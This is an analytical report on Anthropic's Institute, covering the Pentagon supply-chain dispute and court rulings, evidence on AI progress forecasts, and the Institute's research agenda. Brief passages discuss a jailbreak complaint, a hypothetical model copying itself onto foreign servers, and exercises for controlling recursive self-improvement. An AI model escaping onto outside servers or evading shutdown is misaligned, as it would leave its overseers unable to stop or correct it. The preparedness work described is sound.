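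An episode in January made the department more suspicious of Anthropic. According to press reports, the company raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about Claude's role in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to how the department had used Claude, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

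Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, Sarah Heck and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

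### What the designation does

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

The law gave him much less power than that. Hegseth relied on two statutes:

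- A 2010 law, known as section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding troops. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system.
- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly. It covers what "any person" might do to a product, including manipulating it.

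Under section 3252, the department could stop a contractor from building Claude into a weapons system, but not from using Claude in its payroll office. Hegseth's announcement prohibited both. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the wider ban.

Anthropic brought two cases on March 9. According to The Decoder, it sued 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President in San Francisco over Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. It challenged the designation made under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because companies can challenge such designations only there.

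Anthropic made much the same claims in both courts. It said the government had denied it a hearing and was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety, which the First Amendment protects. It also said its conduct didn't meet either law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government replied that it couldn't trust a supplier that insisted on limiting lawful military operations. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war.

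Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon contract made up roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The reaction of other customers was a greater risk to the company. More than a hundred businesses asked it about the government's actions. According to court filings that Field described, Anthropic estimated that at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and in the worst case several billion, of its 2026 revenue was at risk.

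### Was the launch a response?

On the day of the launch, Field asked Clark about the dispute. Clark said that Anthropic had been working on the Institute for a while, and that the dispute had not "directly changed" its planned research. But he said it had "affirmed" Anthropic's decision to give the public more information, because the previous weeks had shown how much people wanted a national conversation about AI.

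Clark also said he had "no concerns" about paying for long-term research while revenue was at risk. He said that people "tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic regards its safety research as a source of profit, not a cost. This makes commercial sense, but it also gave the company a reason to announce the institute quickly, because a research body devoted to the public benefit is good publicity when customers are asking whether they should leave.

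The timing makes it unlikely that the dispute led Anthropic to create the Institute. Clark dates his interest in the new role to November 2025. The Pentagon had probably begun asking Anthropic to drop its restrictions by then, but the talks were private and polite, and Hegseth did not threaten the designation until February 24, 15 days before the launch. In that time, Anthropic could have renamed three existing teams and written an announcement, but it would have struggled to recruit three senior people, one of whom had to arrange leave from a university. The Washington office announced the same day was an older plan, which Axios had reported in September 2025.

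Heck's presence at the meeting with Hegseth is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. She was representing Anthropic in its most important policy negotiation two weeks before the company announced that she would take over from Clark. This suggests that the handover was already under way, although Lin's order doesn't list everyone who attended.

The exact date is harder to explain. Anthropic could have waited a few weeks, and Clark's comments to Field don't rule out that the dispute affected its choice not to. Most likely, Anthropic had planned the Institute for months and saw no reason to delay it, and perhaps saw some advantage in announcing it that week.

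### The ruling in San Francisco

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but left the department free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The government punished the company the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason it had become a greater risk. The government also had not acted as if it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

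The technical evidence also favored Anthropic. Once the company hands over a model, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see what the department asks it. The department and its contractors test every new model before they use it. The government dropped its argument that Anthropic had a back door and instead cited a lack of "trust". It still worried that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgments into a future model. Lin answered that this risk did not set Anthropic apart, because many technology suppliers could tamper with their products without detection.

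She also held that section 3252 was aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that argues openly over contract terms, and that the department had skipped steps required by the law and its own rules. It never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to tell the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude.

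### The appeals court in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 a three-judge panel declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, even though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

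The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic, from filers including former military leaders, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges. It lists one brief supporting the government, by Thayer.

On September 25 the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both. They reasoned as follows:

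- **The definition.** The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. It does not require a bad motive. Anthropic may have noble intentions, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
- **Control.** It doesn't matter that Anthropic cannot reach a model already in use, because it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the military can't rely on old versions forever.
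- **Alternatives.** Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.
- **Notice.** The need for speed allowed the department to hear Anthropic's objections after excluding it. The department later considered those objections and rejected them, so an earlier hearing would have made no difference.
- **Speech.** The Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

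Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it too means deliberate, deceptive subversion, which does not describe a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading seems better. Makers build limits into AI models, as they do with many other products. If any such limit can count as manipulation, the law gives the secretary power over almost every supplier, with little to restrain its use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's argument about new versions is harder to dismiss, because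 a military that depends on Claude will need updates and has to get them from Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin could reach different results on the definition because they were applying different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252. On free speech, though, they drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events. In the majority's favor, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the break came only when it refused the clause. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the department gave it a high-level security clearance. The refusal alone can explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but it can't easily explain Trump's order or the ban on contractors, which were at issue in Lin's case but not in the D.C. Circuit's.

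The disagreement matters to the Institute because if the government can blacklist a company for its public statements, the company's researchers have reason to be careful about what they say. In a brief to Lin, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

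Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. The request was pending when he wrote on November 20, and the court does not appear to have decided it by early December.

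In the meantime both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies can use it, as can contractors for unrelated business. The government's appeal against Lin's March order is on hold, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal against her August ruling.

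### Other dealings with the government

While it fought Anthropic in court, the government wanted the company's newest technology. In April Anthropic offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work and briefed senior officials on it. Anthropic called Amodei's April 17 talks at the White House productive. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Mythos around that time. Anthropic and the government were still discussing joint work in late August.

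Relations got worse in June, when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two new Claude models under temporary export controls imposed by the Commerce Department. Developers in India lost access to the models overnight, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Public accounts give little detail about the reasons, but commentary by The Algorithmic Bridge connects the order to a complaint that users could "jailbreak" Claude Fable 5, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The complaint apparently came from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. If so, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for restricting Claude too much while the Commerce Department thought it had restricted Claude too little.

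Also in June, a presidential memo barred AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. This rule deals with the danger Michael described in March without excluding any supplier. It looks like one of the milder measures that Lin later faulted the department for not discussing.

On September 10, before the courts had settled the dispute, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Winning the rehearing would clear Anthropic of the label, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic again.

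## Has the prediction of far more dramatic progress held up?

The prediction has mostly held up so far. Since March 2026, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and rewritten very large programs in days or months. But public models still do poorly at work that needs judgment, and most companies report no effect of AI on their profits. The prediction runs until March 2028 and is worded so loosely that it would be hard to prove wrong.

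### What Anthropic predicted

In the March announcement, Anthropic predicted that "far more dramatic progress will follow in the next two years" than in its first five, when it went from having no product to building models that find severe security flaws. Its reason was that improvements in AI compound. It didn't explain how, but one way is that a better model helps researchers build the next one sooner.

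Anthropic also said that extremely powerful AI was coming "far sooner than many think", and pointed to an essay of October 2024 for what it meant. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, defines powerful AI as a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
- It can do anything a person working remotely can do with a computer, and does it better than the most capable humans.
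- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated the definition and saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years, and a very strong chance within the next few. Clark expected it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, which was at the early end of that range.

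The announcement gives no measure of progress, and whether the prediction holds up depends on which one is used. If progress means absolute gain, the prediction could hardly fail, because anything that doubles every seven months will gain more in the next two years than in its entire history, even at a constant growth rate. If "more dramatic" instead means multiplying capabilities by more than the previous five years did, growth would have to become much faster than it has ever been.

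A fair test lies somewhere between these. By March 2028, the prediction will have failed if models have improved no faster than before 2024 and still fall well short of Amodei's definition, and it will have clearly succeeded if a model meets most of it.

### Measuring progress by the length of a task

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

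p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

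In February 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. To project it forward, multiply by 2 once for each doubling period that passes:

| Doubling time | Start | After 9 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 hours | 57 hours | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| 7 months | 12 hours | 29 hours | 39 hours | 129 hours |

By early 2028, on the faster trend, a model could do half of the tasks that take a person more than four months of full-time work. On the slower trend, it could do half of the tasks that take a person about three weeks.

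METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. Since 2024, the doubling time has been about four months, or three counting only models from 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar speedup in its own index, which combines many benchmarks. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to December 2025 as in the two years before.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post from early 2026, predicted that the faster pace wouldn't last. It attributed the speed-up largely to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power, but expanding it would get harder once it used a large share. The post therefore expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

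Early results suggested faster progress than Cotra had expected. In January 2026, she forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought this was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and by May, according to Clark, she thought about 100 hours was a reasonable expectation. She works at METR, so unfamiliarity with the measure doesn't explain the error.

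The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had measured how long humans took for just five of those. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

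Time horizon estimates also depend on statistical choices. METR (2026) estimated in March that one correction might lower the latest horizons by about 30%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

Multiplying a task's length by a given factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30. A small improvement in a model can therefore raise its time horizon from two minutes to 30. Clark puts the best horizon at 4 minutes in 2023 and 40 minutes in 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be an artifact. This doesn't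 explain the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, because Fithian found that difficulty does increase with length in that range.

### Clark's forecast for 2028

In May, Clark (2026) published *Automating AI Research*, which made a more specific forecast than the March announcement, where no event, date or probability was given. He estimated a more than 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027.

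Even this is open to argument. The essay requires a model that *could* train a successor, whether or not any company lets it, and doesn't specify that the successor must be better. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark described a system that people could tell to "make a better version of yourself", which is a harder test.

His case rests on the view that AI research is mostly engineering. Now and then someone has a transformative idea, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rest of the time, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. Clark argued that AI was already good at many pieces of this work:

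| Task | Earlier result | Latest result Clark cited |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

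For comparison, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make that training run four times as fast. AI was weaker at fine-tuning small models to do well on tests. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for versions that professional researchers had prepared.

Clark himself raised the main objection, which was that AI had not yet produced radical new ideas, and that good engineering won't be enough if research needs them. This was why he favored 2028 over 2027. He added that if the forecast fails, it will mean the current technology has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

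Another objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. METR's *Notes* include a March finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-Bench's automatic tests. A score of 93.9% on such tests is therefore a poor guide to how often a model's work is good enough to use.

Computing power could also be a bottleneck. Amodei's 2024 essay lists things that more intelligence cannot speed up, including experiments that have to happen one after another. Testing whether a new training method works on a large model requires training one, which takes a lot of time and many chips. AI could choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

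Other forecasters expect a later date. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa described a simple model that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Axios noted that Anthropic's warnings are also a "positioning play" that strengthens its brand as the responsible AI company. Clark has an interest in people believing that AI is about to become extremely powerful, but he based the forecast on public evidence.

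### Mathematics and software since March

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Claude found the proof, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude moved far ahead near the end, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

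Several other results came within weeks of it. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding open problem about the limits of quantum computers. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt, Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

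These results weaken Clark's main doubt about his own forecast. The evidence of creativity he could cite in May included a project in which a Gemini model tried around 700 problems and solved 13, only one of which the mathematicians involved found interesting. Half a year later, AI had settled one of the most famous questions in mathematics. But Clark also warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI, and that caution still applies. A computer can check a proof, which makes it easier to train a model and to know when it has succeeded, but there is no comparable way to check whether a new line of research is worth two years of work.

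Software projects also grew much larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines to a different programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, the engineer who did most of the work estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

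This doesn't mean that models have a time horizon of a year. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, and much of a rewrite can be. The old program also serves as an exact specification for the new one, which most software projects lack.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's newest measurements, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. The models did much worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were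 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ten days later, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a more direct comparison. METR randomly gave people either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from changing models within a single year, but it comes from a pilot with only one task, on which progress is easy to measure.

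### Everyday work, adoption and profit

Progress looks less impressive in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that the best model available on September 1 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's figures (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon implied by Google's (about 9 minutes).

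The gap is probably not as bad as it looks. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch's index, not from METR's tests, and real requests are often vague or depend on things the model hasn't been told. Some may be impossible for anyone. A model can complete a clearly specified task that would take a person days and still fail more than one in five short, messy ones. But research at an AI company is mostly messy tasks, so Naam's comparison is a serious objection to forecasts, like Clark's, that draw on benchmarks. Naam could say little about Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data and redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

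Epoch's staff reached a similar result by testing six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, on some of the staff's own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the staff would expect of an employee.

Businesses are adopting AI gradually. About a quarter of US firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not risen. Even in software, where AI is strongest, it raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to research described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

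None of this contradicts the March prediction, which was about progress in AI, not how quickly companies would profit from it. In his essay, Amodei expects habits, laws and the speed of the physical world to hold back even a country of geniuses. But slow adoption counts against Anthropic's further claim that society will "shortly" have to confront massive changes to jobs and the economy. If firms take years to reorganize around a new model, society has longer to prepare than the pace of research suggests.

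### Nine months out of twenty-four

Time horizon measurements are still too imprecise to show whether progress has sped up. After nine months, the horizon would be 57 hours on the faster trend and 29 on the slower one. That is a twofold difference, while the top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was more than twelve times the bottom. Longer tasks can narrow this uncertainty, even for models METR has already measured. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon.

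Amodei's definition is more informative. Models can now prove famous unsolved theorems, use a computer and work for days with little help, which covers a good part of his list. Public models don't outperform the best people at everything a remote worker does, and on Epoch's tasks they didn't match an ordinary employee. Clark's expectation of powerful AI by the end of 2026 therefore looks too early, unless a stronger, unreleased model is much better at such work.

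The two-year prediction has held up better. It will probably come true in the ordinary sense of the words, because the mathematical results alone go well beyond anything AI had done by March. For it to come true in the stronger sense, AI would have to fit Amodei's description by March 2028. That depends mainly on whether models improve as quickly at judgment as they have at tasks a computer can check. There is still little evidence that they will, and the failed test designs at METR count against it. Clark's 60% for the end of 2028 seems defensible but somewhat high, since training a successor would involve many decisions that require judgment.

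## What did the Institute promise to study and publish?

On May 7, 2026, the Institute published a research agenda of 35 topics, from the future of junior jobs to the control of AI that builds its own successor. It promised to release more data on how people use Claude and on how AI had sped up Anthropic's own work. It set no deadlines and didn't explain what would happen if a finding hurt the company.

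In March, Anthropic had named a few very broad problems. It wrote the agenda with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff from across the company, and broke those problems into questions a researcher could start work on. Twelve of the topics cover the economy, 11 cover what happens when people and organizations use AI, six cover threats and resilience, and six cover AI-driven research. Axios, which saw the agenda first, headlined its report "Intelligence explosion", which relates only to the last group.

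### Economic diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy. Anthropic asks whether AI companies, working as an industry and with government, could turn "dials" to control how fast AI spreads in each sector, and whether the public would clearly benefit. The dials would be similar to the tools of central banks, which influence inflation by setting an interest rate and by announcing in advance what they expect to do with it (forward guidance).

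Anthropic doesn't say what the dials would be. One could be a cap on how much legal work the companies' models do each month. Another could be a year's notice before they release an agent that replaces call center staff, which would work like a central bank's forward guidance and give workers time to retrain. No company could do this alone, because its customers would switch to a rival. An agreement among rivals to restrict supply would normally break antitrust law, which may be why the question includes government. Even with government involved, businesses could turn to open-weight models, which their developers can't recall.

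A central bank also has a legal mandate, an inflation target and regular figures that show whether it is meeting that target. Nobody has agreed on how fast AI should spread through accounting, for example, or even on how to measure its spread. The need for dials may also be less urgent than the agenda implies. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reports that Clark predicted in September that AI would improve very quickly but enter the economy more slowly than people think.

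Another question is how people will become experts if AI does the work that trains them. Law firms and banks give simple tasks to paralegals and junior analysts, some of whom later become senior staff. If AI does those tasks more cheaply, each firm has a reason to stop hiring juniors and recruit experienced people from its competitors. If every firm does this, there will be no new experienced people to recruit. The shortage would take years to appear in employment statistics, but Claude's usage data could show much sooner which junior tasks firms are giving to AI.

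Anthropic says it is undecided about how AI will affect the size of firms. If three people can do work that used to take 300, small companies could compete with large ones. But AI may also make it easier to gather a company's knowledge in one place, which would favor large firms and give them more reason to monitor their workers.

### Threats and resilience

Much of this area belongs to the Frontier Red Team. The work starts from the fact that useful and dangerous abilities tend to improve together. A model that gets better at biology also gets better at designing biological weapons. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Anthropic also wants to know how society could prepare for when such safeguards fail.

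During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for use in a nuclear crisis. One of Anthropic's questions is what the equivalent would be for an AI crisis. It suggests that the line might connect a company with a government, or two companies. Including companies makes sense because a developer may be the first to notice that something has gone wrong.

Suppose Anthropic discovered that a model had copied itself onto servers in another country. The company would need to reach someone with the authority to shut those servers down, probably within hours. It would also have to prove the warning was real, which is harder now that AI can imitate voices and forge documents. And it might have to reveal technical details that it normally keeps from competitors and foreign governments.

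Clark told Axios that rival nations in the Cold War "found ways to talk to each other" about a technology that threatened humanity's existence. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in 1963, only after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline between a company and a government would also depend on some trust, and Anthropic was suing the US government when it published the agenda.

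Anthropic also asks how regulation, insurance and infrastructure, which take years to respond, can keep up with AI capabilities that can advance in months. It is interested in whether markets could help by pricing risks in advance. For example, an insurer could charge a hospital more for cyberattack cover if the hospital is slow to install security updates, which would give it a reason to improve before an attack. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and a new kind of attack has none. They might be able to use tests of what the latest models can do instead.

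### AI systems in the wild

Anthropic suggested that the law on abandoned ships offers lessons about unattended AI agents. It didn't specify which rules it had in mind, but two parts of maritime law look useful. In countries that have joined the 2007 Nairobi convention on wrecks, a ship's registered owner must pay to remove a hazardous wreck, and owners of all but small ships must carry insurance for this. Under the law of salvage, someone who rescues a ship in danger can claim a reward.

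Similar rules for AI would make whoever launched an agent pay for stopping it, and require insurance for agents that could do serious damage. They might also reward an outsider who safely shut down a runaway agent. The comparison with ships is weakest for agents that can copy themselves, since ships can't. Anthropic also asks whether some existing laws apply to AI agents but shouldn't.

One question in the Societal Impacts team's part of the agenda is what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models. Anthropic wants to measure large changes in opinions, writing style and ways of solving problems that result from shared use of AI. Its own data is not enough, because it can see what people ask Claude but not what they later write or believe. It also needs a comparison with people who don't use AI, because essays could become more alike for other reasons, such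 as social media or a change in school teaching.

Outside researchers could supply some of what is missing. The agenda includes the question of which tools and transparency rules would let people outside AI companies study how the public uses AI. The Societal Impacts team offers independent researchers a dataset, which is a partial answer.

### AI-driven R&D

Anthropic suggests that the ability to do AI research may be a "natural dividend" of making models generally more capable, much as better programming skills made them better at hacking. If so, a developer can't avoid recursive self-improvement by not training for it, and has to decide how to control it.

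Anthropic asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which Clark described to Axios as AI systems suddenly starting to improve at blinding speed. It also asks what kind of tabletop exercise would really test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. In a tabletop exercise, participants respond to an imaginary emergency that the organizers reveal step by step.

For example, the organizers might announce that a new model has cut the time needed to train its successor from three months to three weeks, using methods that no engineer fully understands. The executives must decide whether to stop the work and when to inform the board and the government. An hour later, they learn that a competitor has achieved the same thing. An exercise like this can expose gaps such as confusion about who has the authority to halt a training run. It is less useful for predicting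 whether executives would give up billions of dollars in revenue, because they lose nothing in the exercise. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have reportedly been running scenarios about a runaway AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

Anthropic also asks at what points people could intervene to slow an explosion, and whether governments or companies should have the power to do it.

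The area covers other sciences too. AI speeds up some fields much more than others, depending on how much data they have, how easily researchers can check a result, and how much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Anthropic asks how large these differences are and which human problems AI will help solve first as a result.

### Promises that can be checked

The agenda contains four promises that are specific enough for outsiders to follow up:

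- more detailed data from the Economic Index, published more often, to give early warning of major disruption to work;
- monthly evidence from a survey about how AI is affecting people's jobs;
- research on which parts of society most need investment in resilience against new security risks from AI;
- more detailed information about how AI tools have sped up Anthropic's own work, with ideas about what recursive self-improvement could mean.

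Anthropic soon kept the first half of its promise about the Economic Index. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) sampled enough conversations to show how usage changes from hour to hour. It also separated people's conversations with Claude from use through the interface that lets businesses build Claude into their own software. It is less clear whether Anthropic now releases the data more often. In mid-November, its public data page still listed the last update as June 26.

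The survey began on April 22, two weeks before the agenda came out. Each month it invites a small random group of Claude users whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old (Anthropic, 2026). An automated interviewer asks how their work has changed, what they expect over the next year, and what they hope an economy shaped by AI will look like in ten years.

Anthropic invites different people to take the survey each month. This reaches a wider range of users and can show whether the average view is changing, but Anthropic can't use it to learn what later happens to a particular worker who feared losing a job. The survey also misses people who don't use Claude and, apparently, those who use it only through an employer's account.

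Anthropic said it would collect answers every month and publish what it learned in future reports, but it gave no dates. The first findings appeared in the June report. Axios described a stronger commitment, writing that Anthropic would publish monthly reports on how AI is reshaping work.

Axios also overstated the promise about Anthropic's own work by saying the company would tell the public "when the machine starts building itself". Anthropic promised "more detailed" information about how its work has already sped up, which almost any new figure would satisfy. It also promised "ideas" about what it still called potential self-improvement. It did not promise to announce recursive self-improvement when it happens, or within any set time afterwards.

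The promise about resilience is the vaguest of the four. Anthropic doesn't say how many areas it will examine or how it will compare them. It could keep the promise with either a general essay or a ranked list with estimated costs, though the list would be far more useful to a government.

### How the Institute could influence Anthropic

In the agenda, Anthropic says the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". It says it might, for example, share data that it would otherwise keep private, as with the Economic Index, or change how it releases its technology. As an example of the second, it cites the analyses of cyber threats that feed into Project Glasswing, its program for using AI to find and fix flaws in important software.

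Both examples show that research can affect what Anthropic does, but they are weak evidence of the Institute's own influence, because the Economic Index and the Frontier Red Team's work on cyber threats both began before the Institute did. Stronger evidence would be a product that Anthropic delayed or redesigned because of the Institute's findings, especially if the change cost the company money.

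The other route is through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic expects the Institute's work to become increasingly important to the trustees. They have no financial stake in the company, which makes them a good audience for unwelcome findings. Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, is also well placed to judge the comparison with interest rates.

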